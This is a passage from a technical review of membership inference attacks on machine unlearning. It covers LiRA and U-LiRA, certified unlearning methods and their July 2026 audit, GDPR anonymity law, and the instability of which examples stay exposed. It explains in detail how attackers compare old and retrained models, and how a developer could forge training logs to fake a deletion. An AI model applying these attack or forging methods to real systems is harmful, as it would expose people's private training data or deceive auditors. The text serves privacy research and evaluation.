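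The precision figures use the realistic thresholds, which are set on shadow models to give an FPR of 0.001%. Each target model had about 25,000 non-members, so that rate allows only 0.25 false positives. An evaluator who sets the threshold on the target itself therefore puts it above every non-member and gets a precision of 100%. On the models with measures against overfitting, the thresholds from shadow models gave an average FPR of 0.033%, more than thirty times the intended rate, and the FPR varied greatly from one target to the next. With 1% members, the standard deviation of precision across targets was 35 percentage points for these models and 45 for those with transfer learning, so an attacker with a single target could hardly know how far to trust a guess.

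The attack also weakened on the other datasets. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. On German traffic signs, it fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, about the rate of random guessing. More leakage remained on CIFAR-100, where the TPR fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, and to 2.4% with transfer learning.

The headline reductions are somewhat too large. One LiRA variant assumes the same spread of logits for every image, and it beat the standard version on the better-trained CIFAR-10 models, with TPRs of 3.5% and 0.83% at an FPR of 0.1%. If an attacker had picked the better variant each time, their TPR would have fallen by factors of about 3 and 12, compared with about 4 and 20 in the table. Some leakage also remained even with transfer learning and borrowed thresholds, when the strictest attack found about 21 of the 25,000 members of an average CIFAR-10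 model.

The study's results don't support average metrics either. On the baseline models, an attack that used a single cut-off for all images had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (60.0% against 55.6%), but at an FPR of 0.1% it found only 0.1% of members, while offline LiRA found 3.3%. Jebreel and colleagues accept that low FPRs are the right place to look for leakage, but dispute how much there is.

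They did not test unlearning, but their results suggest that an evaluator should test it on models trained as carefully as the ones people will use, because an overfitted model gives the unlearning method more to remove. They also found that the ratio of the two losses predicted LiRA's success fairly well across 41 configurations, with a rank correlation of 0.78, so it could serve as a warning sign that takes little compute. It would be a poor warning sign for over-unlearning, though, because gradient ascent can make one person's example stand out however well the original model generalised.

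### Whether the same examples stay vulnerable

An evaluator may want to find the most exposed people once and then test or protect them. To check whether that works, Jebreel and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times, training 256 new models each time and changing only the random seeds. They counted an image as vulnerable in a run if the attack, at a nominal FPR of 0.001%, detected it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

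For any two runs, about half of the images that were vulnerable in either run were vulnerable in both. Across all twelve runs, 4,833 images were vulnerable in at least one run, but only 367 (7.6%) were vulnerable in every run. Adding four runs with different settings, such as another architecture, reduced this overlap to 2.5%.

A stricter standard than counting an image after one detection in 128 models did not give steadier results. Among images that produced no false alarms, none was detected in at least half of its 128 models in all twelve runs. This test is also strict because one false alarm in any run excludes an image.

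Rankings were more consistent across runs. The researchers ranked the images by the gap between their typical likelihood ratios in models trained with and without them. Over all 50,000 images, the rankings from different runs had an average rank correlation of 0.835. The top 1%, or 500 images, still changed a good deal, with two runs sharing 330 of them on average and all twelve sharing 134. But about 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 6%. When the researchers took the top 2.24% of each ranking, 368 images were common to all runs, almost the same number as with the threshold, but the number selected at least once was 2,280 instead of 4,833.

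Jebreel and colleagues conclude that LiRA is more useful for ranking examples by risk than for picking out a small vulnerable set from one run. An evaluator who accepts this would test a large share of the ranking, perhaps the top 10%, instead of only the ten or twenty highest-scoring images.

A released model can still expose people despite this instability. Jebreel and colleagues write that instability across runs "does not imply the absence of risk for a fixed deployed model".

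### Whether knowing about membership does any harm

Three of the same researchers go further in a literature review, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026). They argue that an attack is a real threat only if five conditions hold. Membership must reveal something sensitive. The model must not be badly overfitted (a gap of at most ten percentage points between training and test accuracy), and it must be good enough to deploy (accuracy within 5% of the best known). The attack must have a precision of at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members, and it must not need more resources than an attacker could reasonably have.

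They applied the last four conditions to 13 well-known attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 37 combinations that reported enough to judge overfitting, 27 used overfitted models. Only 12 of 50 combinations used competitive models. Precision was high enough in 16 of the 61 combinations. Eight of the 13 attacks required a lot of computation. No attack met all four conditions.

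However, the strongest attacks did well on precision, with LiRA passing on four of five datasets and the newer RMIA on all five. Their main weaknesses were the quality of the target models and the computation they required. The LiRA re-examination partly addresses the first weakness, since its CIFAR-10 models with transfer learning meet the review's standards for overfitting and accuracy. When 10% of the samples were members, LiRA's precision on these models was 71%, or 84% for the variant with a fixed spread, so it fell short of 95% on a model someone might deploy.

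The cost condition is harder to accept. The review rates any attack that needs two or more extra models as expensive, because the attacker's effort would then exceed the developer's. Training two extra models takes about a quarter of an hour for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but would be beyond almost everyone for a large language model. It seems more sensible to compare the attacker's effort with the potential gain, and one set of shadow models can be used to attack thousands of people.

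The most original part of the review is what it calls the membership paradox. Suppose an attacker knows someone's age, postcode and sex and wants to learn their diagnosis. If the training set covers only part of the population, the matching record might belong to somebody else, so the person can plausibly deny that it is theirs. If the training set covers everybody, the attacker already knows the person is in it, so a membership attack adds nothing.

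This argument works well when an attacker uses membership to infer some other fact, but less well when membership is itself the secret, as with a model trained only on patients of an addiction clinic. The review acknowledges such cases but still requires an inference that leaves no doubt. An attacker who has the person's complete scan has little reason to worry about similar records from other people, and an employer might reject an applicant on a 70% suspicion. Jebreel and colleagues would reply that 70% leaves room for denial, which is true, but the applicant can deny the suspicion only if they know about it.

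### What European law counts as a likely attack

The review bases its cost condition on Recital 26 of the GDPR. Under the recital, identifiability depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. An attacker with unlimited resources is therefore not the legal standard.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB applies this test to the question of whether an AI model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. Parts of the opinion support focusing on realistic attacks. It refers to membership inference "in realistic scenarios" and lets authorities expect different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can attack with unknown methods, and an internal one that only employees can use. It also lists measures against overfitting, as well as differential privacy, among the things authorities should examine.

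Other parts of the opinion support using worst-case metrics. The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model has to be insignificant "for any data subject", and a low average does not establish that. Authorities should consider how unusual the training records are, what happens if the model leaks, and how technology is developing. They also have to consider attacks by the developer, who has the training code and may still have the old model. The opinion cites the original LiRA paper as evidence that inference is possible.

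So the law limits which attackers count but protects every person against those attackers. An evaluator could do the same by weakening the attacker to a plausible level and still reporting results for the most exposed people. The opinion sets no threshold for an insignificant TPR, and it covers anonymity, not whether a developer has properly carried out an erasure request.

The wording could change, because the EU is revising the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data. The revision is not yet law, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

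### Why today's attacker may be too weak a guide

Low base rates protect people only from attackers who know nothing about them. A former partner may know that someone visited a certain clinic in the year the clinic collected its training data. If that puts the chance of membership at 30%, the attack from the table with a ratio of 8.53 raises it to 79%. Part of that 79% comes from what the partner already suspected, but the attack still turns a suspicion into a fairly confident belief.

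Attacks also improve. In 2020, Jayaraman and colleagues tested an older loss-based attack on shopping records, and it reached a precision of at most 73% with equal numbers of members and non-members. Their own attack, Morgan, reached 98%, and 97.5% with ten non-members for every member. Morgan added small amounts of noise to a record and counted how often the loss rose, because training tends to leave members near a low point of the loss. It also ignored records with extremely low loss, since many were just easy to classify. The target model was badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on training data and 71% on new data, so this would not count as a realistic threat by the review's standard. But both attacks targeted the same model, so the improvement came from the method. Attacks also take less computation than they did. RMIA typically uses one to four extra models, compared with 32 to 256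 for LiRA.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model when a better attack appears. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't take those copies back, and the protection has to last as long as the data stays sensitive. Copies downloaded before unlearning still contain whatever the model learned from the deleted records.

### Attackers who kept the old model's answers

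An attacker can benefit from the old model with only its saved answers, which anyone who used the service before the deletion could have. The usual unlearning game leaves this attacker out, so in this respect even U-LiRA assumes an attacker with too little access.

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built an attack for this situation. The attacker queries both versions of the model with the target's record and gets two lists of probabilities, with one probability per label. They sort the lists and either subtract one from the other or join them. The attacker then uses a simple classifier, which they have trained on pairs of shadow models from before and after a deletion, to judge whether the change looks like that of a deleted record or of one that neither model saw.

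The researchers unlearned one record at a time by fully retraining the model without it. One decision tree, which predicted people's income, was hardly overfitted, with 85.3% accuracy on training data and 83.4% on new data. An ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC of 0.497, no better than chance, but an attack using both the original and retrained models had an AUC of 0.882. For a logistic regression on another dataset, using both models raised the AUC from 0.490 to 0.983. On a small network for handwritten digits, the attack using both models was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.511.

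Retraining can't prevent this, because the information is in the old model. Suppose the old model gave Anna's true label a probability of 95% and the retrained one gives it 60%. Many people whose records weren't in the training data also get 95%, so that number alone is weak evidence that Anna's was. But the 60% shows that a model trained on nearly the same data, without her record, is much less confident in her label. A LiRA attacker has to train shadow models to learn that, and here the developer has supplied one by retraining.

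Differential privacy in the original training limits what an attacker can learn from the old and new models together, which perfect unlearning alone does not. Suppose the original training satisfies ε-differential privacy for Anna's record, and the developer then retrains independently without it. The new model has the same distribution whether or not the original data included her record, so seeing both models cannot reveal more than ε allows.

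Chen and colleagues also needed few of the assumptions that critics object to. Five shadow versions of the original model were enough for nearly the full effect. Shadow models trained on New York data reached an AUC of 0.944 against a model trained on New York data and 0.931 against one trained on Los Angeles data. Deleting many records together helped hide each one. For the logistic regression, deleting 0.2% of the records at once lowered the AUC from 0.972 to 0.842. These results are all averages, so they don't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

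The comparison can also expose people who never requested deletion. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider a user who requests deletion in order to learn about the data that remains. The attacker queries both models and calculates how much the probability of the correct label has changed. The change is small for retained examples, because both models were trained on them and memorized them, and larger for examples that neither model was trained on.

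When the model was fully retrained after 5% of the data was removed, this attack had a balanced accuracy of 91% to 94% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on photographs of house numbers. Using only the new model's confidence, the same method reached 83% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on the house numbers. The method pooled all examples and used four shadow original models, each with 16 unlearned versions.

Xue and colleagues attribute the shift in outputs on unseen examples to the loss of features learned from the deleted data. Some of the shift may instead come from training twice, since chance alone makes two models disagree more about unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy on new images fell from 81% to 67% after retraining, a large drop to attribute to deleting 5% of the data. On the house-number images, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, yet the attack still gained about 12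 points. If chance accounts for much of this, any routine retraining would give an attacker the same advantage, even if nobody had requested deletion.

The objection about overfitting applies here too, because all of these models classified their training images perfectly. Stopping training early reduced the attack's success on one house-number model from 82% to 63% and lowered the model's accuracy by about five percentage points. Differential privacy brought the attack close to chance but cut accuracy by 33% to 43%. Chen and colleagues found that publishing only the predicted label reduced the AUC of their own attack to roughly 0.5, with less loss of accuracy. They warn that an attacker may be able to reconstruct much of the hidden probabilities by querying the model with many slightly altered versions of the same record.

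## The case that only proven guarantees show unlearning

One view is that no failed attack can show that a model has forgotten someone, so a claim that covers every attack and every person needs a proof about the unlearning algorithm. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as a procedure for updating the model together with a certificate that the procedure works. Experiments can support the certificate, but in privacy-sensitive uses "they are not enough alone".

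### Why the finished model is not proof

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that even someone who can read every parameter may be unable to tell whether a developer used a particular example in training. Each update to a neural network usually follows the average gradient of a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A developer can therefore look for a batch that leaves out the example and still produces nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

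They tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For an update that had used the example, they drew many random batches from the rest of the data and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting parameters were about 0.000001 away from the original ones. Smaller batches gave much larger errors. When they drew the batches from 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below 0.0001.

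A dishonest developer could use forging to answer a deletion request without changing the model. The developer would replace the batches containing the deleted example in the training log, then present the log as proof that the model was never trained on that example. An auditor who recomputed each update would find only tiny discrepancies, and auditors have to tolerate some because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues tested single updates, not a whole log, and acknowledge that a stricter check might catch their forgeries.

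They conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm, and that developers need to give auditors evidence that they ran it. Certified methods need this evidence too, because a proof about an algorithm doesn't show that a company ran it. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a checkable proof that it executed a given program.

Forging, in which a developer picks batches to imitate a deleted example, undermines any definition of unlearning that requires only that retraining could have produced the final parameters. It does not undermine (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares the distributions of the resulting models and fixes the training algorithm, including how it draws batches, so a developer who picks batches this way is running a different algorithm.

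*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable", but it replaces the retrained model with a statistical independence condition that an auditor can test on the model's outputs. Together with a limit on lost accuracy, this condition implies approximate unlearning. However, a test on a finite sample can miss a dependence that affects only a few people, so passing it would not prove unlearning either.

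### How certified methods bound the worst case

Certified methods usually limit the distance between the unlearned model and the model it should resemble, and add noise. If the limit is known, enough Gaussian noise hides the difference between the two models from every possible attack. Two recent methods for neural networks obtain that limit in different ways.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, impose it by force. Their method, model clipping, works as follows.

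1. The developer adds noise to the original model's parameters.
2. The developer takes one training step on the retained data.
3. If the list of parameters, treated as a vector, is now longer than a chosen radius C, the developer scales it down to length C.
4. The developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter, then repeats steps 2 to 4.
5. After enough rounds, the developer fine-tunes the model on the retained data in the ordinary way.

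After step 3, any two models are at most 2C apart, whatever data they came from. The noise in step 4 then makes them harder to tell apart. Each round leaves ε unchanged and multiplies δ by

θ = Q(ε/r − r/2) − e^ε · Q(ε/r + r/2), with r = 2C/σ

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With ε = 1 and σ equal to C, θ is about 0.51, so 18 rounds bring δ from 1 to below 0.00001. The final fine-tuning cannot weaken the guarantee, because it uses only retained data.

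The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the loss or how the developer trained the original model. It compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set and then put through the same clipping and noise. The main drawback is that every parameter receives noise, so the total noise grows with the size of the network. Koloskova and colleagues tested a network with 20,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. If σ equalled C, the noise vector for that network would be about 141 (√20,000) times as long as the clipped parameter vector. They acknowledge that this makes the method difficult to apply to very large models.

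With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a random tenth of the data to forget, model clipping took 24 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while retraining took 30. A related method, which clips gradients instead of the model, took 23. During its noisy phase, accuracy fell almost to zero before fine-tuning restored it. Koloskova and colleagues therefore describe unlearning as finding a new starting point for training that keeps some information from the old model. On CIFAR-100, they trained only the last layers of a pretrained network, and gradient clipping needed 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with group-level differential privacy never exceeded 20% accuracy on that task, even at ε = 50.

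Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, calculate the distance instead of imposing it. The developer trains for T steps, saves a checkpoint K steps before the end, and adds noise to the finished model. After a deletion request, the developer returns to the checkpoint, trains for K steps on the retained data and adds noise again. The checkpoint still reflects the deleted data, so it has drifted away from where training without that data would have led. The noise has to cover this drift:

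σ = (2mG / (Lnε)) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · h(K)

Here m is the number of deleted examples out of n, G bounds the size of any example's gradient, and L bounds how fast gradients change as the parameters move. The factor h(K) is zero when K = T, because rewinding to the start is the same as retraining. For shorter rewinds, h(K) grows exponentially with the length of training. If the step size times L is 0.1 and the forget set is small, h(K) is about 44 for 40 training steps with a rewind of 5, but about 4 × 10¹⁶ for 400 training steps with a rewind of 50.

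The proof applies only if both limits hold everywhere and training is full-batch, meaning every update uses the entire dataset. Few developers train neural networks that way. Mu and Klabjan used large mini-batches to save computation and estimated L and G by sampling, so their proof does not strictly cover their own experiments.

### The July 2026 audit

Sarmasarkar and colleagues attacked both certified methods and four others that had no valid guarantee in the setting they tested. Two of the three auditors, Koloskova and Koyejo, had helped develop model clipping. Their audit has four steps.

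1. The auditor sets aside about a tenth of the training data as possible forget examples and divides it into m batches.
2. The auditor picks half of these batches at random, trains a model on them and the retained data, and then unlearns them. The model never sees the other half.
3. From the unlearned model, the auditor labels r/2 batches "unlearned" and r/2 "never seen", and abstains on the rest.
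4. The auditor counts the correct guesses, of which chance would give r/2, and averages the count over several runs.

The auditor also knows the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. This makes the attack stronger than usual, but both certified guarantees are meant to hold against it. The auditor carries out 50 practice runs and fits two bell curves to each example's logits, much as in U-LiRA. The auditor then scores each batch by adding up its log-likelihood ratios, and labels the highest-scoring batches "unlearned" and the lowest-scoring ones "never seen".

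Certified methods add noise that hides most of the signal from any one batch, so the researchers used only six large batches for these methods. There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six. The auditor learns what models look like after each choice and picks the one that best fits the model being audited, without abstaining.

To turn correct guesses into a bound on ε, Sarmasarkar and colleagues treat the random choice of batches as a secret and the guesses as a noisy report about it. Local differential privacy limits such reports. It requires that any two secrets produce any given report with probabilities that differ by at most a fixed factor. Because (ε, 0)-unlearning lets two unlearned models differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε), the guesses satisfy local differential privacy with parameter 2ε. If there are N equally likely choices, the auditor can identify the right one with a probability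 of at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + N − 1)

A longer formula applies when only some of the guesses are correct. The researchers solve it for the highest value that the results rule out at 95% confidence, then halve it to get the bound on ε.

The audit covered CIFAR-100 and a network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's dialogue. For CIFAR-100, the forget pool was either drawn at random or taken from mostly different classes than the retained data. For Shakespeare, the pool held the lines of 33 of the 300 roles.

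| Method | Valid guarantee in this setting? | CIFAR-100, random pool | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Yes | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
| Rewind-to-delete | Yes | small | small | not tested |
| Hessian-based correction | No | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Alternating training and gradient ascent | No | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.2 to 14.4 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | No | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
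| Fine-tuning on retained data | No | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |

The entries are lower bounds on ε, and each range covers different settings of the same method. Certified methods gave low bounds throughout, while heuristic methods often gave bounds in the tens. But some heuristic methods, including gradient ascent on the Shakespeare text, gave bounds close to zero even though nobody has proved a guarantee for them.

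The method with the highest bound, 142.5, corrects the model in one step using the Hessian, a matrix describing the curvature of the loss, and then adds a little noise. Sarmasarkar and colleagues write that its proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. They take the result as a warning against relying on a certificate whose assumptions do not hold.

Other researchers describe the assumptions differently. Mu and Klabjan list the method among those for non-convex losses. So do Koloskova and colleagues, who say its proof needs a smooth loss, a unique best model and knowledge of the loss's curvature at that model. A developer could hardly verify those conditions for an ordinary neural network either. Whichever description is right, the audit shows that the method had no useful guarantee as the researchers ran it.

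More noise lowered the bound but also made the model less accurate. With five times the noise, the bound fell to 28.5 and test accuracy fell from 51% to 42%. With ten times the noise, the bound was 0.2 and accuracy was 19%. A developer who looked only at the bound would choose the version with ten times the noise, despite its low accuracy.

### What the large bounds measure

The auditor was often wrong even when the lower bound was 80, so a bound that high does not mean it could identify every deleted image. The next table gives the audit's bounds for gradient ascent on CIFAR-100, where each of the 4,500 batches was a single image. The last column shows the approximate share of correct guesses that each bound implies, calculated from the audit's formula.

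| Guesses per run | Lower bound on ε | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.5 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 80.7 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 90.1 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 79.8 | 66% |
| 4,000 | 66.6 | 63% |

As the auditor makes more guesses, the bound first rises because the extra guesses add evidence, then falls because the auditor has to guess about images that provide little evidence. The bound can reach 90 with only 71% of guesses correct because it applies to the whole selection of 2,250 deleted images, and weak evidence about each image adds up, as it did for the publisher who withdrew 1,000 articles.

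The audit can therefore refute a guarantee for the whole forget set, but its ε does not describe the most exposed person. If one of 3,000 images became fully identifiable, the auditor would gain only about half a correct guess per run. The top row is more informative about exposed people. When the auditor guessed on only the 100 clearest cases, nearly nine in ten guesses were right, so some images were much easier to identify than the average suggests.

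### What a bound near zero measures

Using six batches limits how large a bound the audit could find for certified methods. Six batches allow 20 possible selections, so even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would give a bound of only about 3.2. With 4,500 batches and 3,000 guesses, the maximum is above 1,000. The bound for gradient ascent was as high as 90 with single-image batches, but at most 1.3 when the researchers used nine batches of 500. Part of the gap between certified and heuristic methods in the main results therefore comes from the batch size.

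The ceiling cannot explain why model clipping scored about zero, since that is far below even 3.2. The guarantee cannot fully explain it either, because Sarmasarkar and colleagues got about zero at every nominal ε they tried, from 1 to 100,000. Any ε above 6.9 allows an attacker to identify every forgotten example at an FPR of 0.1%, so a guarantee of ε = 100,000 gives practically no protection.

The method may remove much more than its proof can show. In the version with ε = 100,000, the maximum allowed length of the parameter vector dropped from 30 to 0.225, and the model went through 4,041 noisy steps before fine-tuning. These steps and the tighter limit could have erased nearly everything the model had learned about individual images. The attack may also have been too weak to find what was left, and we can't tell from the audit which explanation is right.

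Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested how much their attack misses by auditing simpler models with convex losses, where they could compare the distributions of the parameters directly. For a linear regression model with noise added once, the audit gave a lower bound of 2.5 when the guarantee was ε = 10, and 4.4 when it was 20. For a one-parameter model with a more elaborate unlearning method, the lower bound was 1.5 when the guarantee was 50. For a logistic model, the lower bound was zero. The audit came closer to the guarantee than it did on neural networks, but a wide gap remained even under these favourable conditions.

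The bounds for rewind-to-delete may instead be low because the model had learned little to begin with. The researchers trained with full batches to satisfy the proof, and for only 40 epochs to keep the noise manageable. The resulting model classified about 4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing.

The audit is good evidence against the heuristic methods with high bounds, but weak evidence for the certified ones. With model clipping at ε = 1, the proof is the reason to expect protection, and the audit checks for serious mistakes in the analysis or code. At ε = 100,000, the only evidence of protection is a failed attack, which supporters of certification reject as evidence for heuristic methods.

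### Guarantees for individual examples

A developer can also certify unlearning with noise fitted to each deletion request, as in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*. During training, the developer records how far each example moves the parameters at each step, which is the length of its gradient times the step size. The developer sums these distances for each example and may give older ones less weight, because later training partly undoes them. After a deletion request, the developer fine-tunes the model on the retained data with noise proportional to the deleted example's total.

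If Anna's record influenced the model ten times as much as Ben's, her deletion needs ten times as much noise to give both the same ε and δ. The required noise varied about tenfold between examples in a test on indoor photographs, which used features from a pretrained image model. Setting the noise separately for each record keeps a worst-case guarantee for each person who asks, without adding as much noise to every deletion as the hardest one needs. If training uses no noise and nobody requests deletion, the model loses no accuracy.

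The proof covers smooth convex losses and, if the original training was noisy, ridge regression (a form of linear regression), so it does not apply to whole neural networks. It covers a single deletion request, which can include several examples, but does not extend directly to a series of requests. An outsider who learned that a deletion had needed unusually heavy noise could infer that the deleted record was unusual. The basic certificate does not count this leak, but the paper calculates the resulting privacy loss separately.

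Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, vary the number of unlearning steps instead of the noise. They calculate a privacy loss for each example from the size of its gradients during noisy training. This loss bounds how much the distribution of trained models could change if the example were missing. Each noisy step on the retained data shrinks the remaining difference by a constant factor, so the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the privacy loss. If a tenfold higher loss requires 50 more steps, a hundredfold higher loss requires about 100 more.

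The theory assumes a smooth loss function with bounded gradients. It also leaves a remainder that further unlearning cannot remove, because training stops before the distribution of models has fully settled. In experiments, the privacy losses predicted which examples would take longest to unlearn, even with ordinary fine-tuning, which adds no noise and falls outside the theorem. A developer has to estimate these privacy losses because they are averages over possible models. For neural networks, they are therefore more useful for deciding whose data to test most carefully than for certifying unlearning.

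*Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for each example that can be added to existing heuristic methods. Its framework, SALA, first estimates two score distributions for each example, one from models trained on it and one from models that were not. During unlearning, SALA pushes the scores of forgotten examples towards the "not trained" distribution and those of retained examples towards the "trained" one. It stops when a chosen share of examples, such as 95%, score within a set range of their targets.

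The measure of success is the gap between the distribution of an example's scores after unlearning and its distribution after retraining. The gap is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Under assumptions that include bell-shaped scores and accurate targets, the gap is provably at most about 0.10 for each example. The average gap in experiments was about 0.11, slightly above that limit, so the assumptions may not have held exactly.

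SALA's stopping rule has a more basic problem. The theorem assumes that each example falls within its range in at least 95% of unlearning runs, but SALA checks only that 95% of examples do so in one run. If the same 5% of examples fell outside their ranges every time, SALA would still stop, and the theorem would not cover them.

Even where the theorem applies, it limits the difference between TPR and FPR, not their ratio. A gap of 0.10 means that an attacker who sees the score can achieve a TPR at most ten percentage points above the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker could still identify a forgotten example 10.1% of the time, which would rule out any ε below 4.6. In differential privacy terms, the bound resembles a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 0.10 for a single output, and that δ is far too large to protect everyone in a dataset of thousands.

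## Does a good average hide people who stay exposed?

The same few people can stay exposed every time even when the average is good, and this could happen with SALA's stopping rule. Experiments suggest that heuristic unlearning often has this kind of problem. Several methods look nearly safe on a random forget set but leave certain examples much easier to identify than the rest. Most of the evidence comes from standard image datasets rather than records about people.

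### Two attacks on the same unlearned models

In 2024, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every classifier, they drew 40 forget sets of 200 images, all from one of the ten classes, and ran each unlearning method on every set. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method, half used as shadow models and half as targets.

U-LiRA was compared with the best population attack the researchers could find, a logistic regression on the target model's outputs. This attack has an advantage over U-LiRA because it learns from the model it attacks.

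Without any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. Two methods, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse, brought the population attack below 55%. SCRUB trains the model to move away from its old predictions on the forget set while keeping them on the retain set. ℓ1-sparse trains on the retain set while pushing many of the model's weights towards zero. For both methods, U-LiRA's lead over random guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's. If the population attack was right 54% of the time, for example, U-LiRA would have been right 58% to 62% of the time. An evaluator who used only the population attack might have called both methods a success.

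These figures pool U-LiRA's guesses over all the images and 5,120 target models, so they are still averages. The comparison shows that a weak attack understates average leakage, but it doesn't show that the leakage is concentrated in a few examples.

For each of the 5,000 images in the class, Hayes and colleagues also took 100 target models that had unlearned the image and compared U-LiRA's average probability of membership before and after unlearning. Most methods lowered this probability for most images, but under every method some images became easier to identify than before. With SCRUB, the probability stayed far above the ideal of one half for some images. The same happened when the forget set came from either of two other classes.

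Chance also affects how exposed an image appears. U-LiRA gave one image an average membership probability above 90%. But when it was run on 100 models that differed only in the order of their training data, it gave the image a probability below 60% on 20 of them and misjudged the image's membership on 10.

The classifiers labelled only 73% of new images correctly. To match earlier unlearning papers, the researchers trained them without randomly distorting the images, a common way to reduce overfitting. LiRA was much weaker on the better-trained models that Jebreel and colleagues tested, so the leakage might be smaller on a model that a company would release.

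### When the average itself is high

The researchers ran a second test on Google's PaLM 2 language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 texts they had written or generated: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts (such as a named person's salary), and 100 false or malicious answers to harmless questions. After 15 passes through the data, the model could reproduce all 300. The researchers then made it unlearn one group at a time, either by gradient ascent or by further training on the other data.

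For the private facts and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below about 80% during ten epochs of unlearning. The population attack was much less accurate, so someone using only that attack could have wrongly concluded that the model had forgotten. Averaging did not hide the leakage in this case, because U-LiRA's average accuracy was high enough to reveal it.

By contrast, after two epochs of unlearning the random strings were hard to tell from strings the model had never seen. But the probabilities the model assigned them then kept falling until the attack could identify them again. A developer who continued past two epochs because the private facts were still exposed would therefore have over-unlearned the strings.

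Hayes and colleagues tried to give each string its own stopping point, dropping it from unlearning once the model assigned it a lower probability than the average across models trained without it. This failed because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probabilities of those already dropped. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

### Testing the examples most at risk

Naderloui and colleagues designed their attack, RULI, to test vulnerable examples directly. They first ran LiRA with 256 shadow models on classifiers that had not unlearned anything. At an FPR of 0.01%, LiRA picked out 627 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images (2.5%), which the researchers called vulnerable. For another 16,586 images, LiRA's probability of membership was within 0.1 percentage points of 50%, and the researchers drew their "protected" images from this safer majority. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of the images were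 vulnerable.

They then built several kinds of forget set, including one that mixed 600 vulnerable images with 600 protected ones, and scored the two groups separately. They kept part of each group out of training for comparison. Both of RULI's hypotheses involve an unlearned model, because unlearning can change a model's output even on images it has never seen.

U-LiRA's published algorithm instead compares unlearned models with retrained ones. But Hayes and colleagues seem to have used unlearned models on both sides of the comparison in their CIFAR-10 experiment, so the difference may be smaller in practice. RULI also replaces the bell curves with a more flexible estimate of the two distributions.

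The table gives the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10, then its TPR at 1% FPR. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning, and NegGrad+ does both at once. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the mixed forget set.

| Method | Random images | Vulnerable images alone | Protected images in the mixed set | Vulnerable images in the mixed set | Accuracy gap |
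|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 51.75%, 3% | 54.5%, 5% | 49.98%, 0% | 68.27%, 8.53% | 7.5 |
| GA+ | 54.75%, 7% | 65%, 6% | 54.17%, 0% | 68.5%, 22.75% | 7.75 |
| NegGrad+ | 52.75%, 4% | 70.25%, 21% | 51.56%, 1.59% | 72.36%, 18.48% | 15.5 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 48%, 1% | 50.5%, 1% | 48.46%, 1.06% | 53.37%, 1.9% | 4 |

SCRUB looks almost perfect on random images, but a random forget set of 600 contains only about 15 vulnerable ones. If the attack classifies 68% of those correctly and guesses on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 50.5%. Even the pooled TPR at an FPR of 1% would be about 1.2%, barely above chance. Measuring how exposed the vulnerable images are requires scoring them separately.

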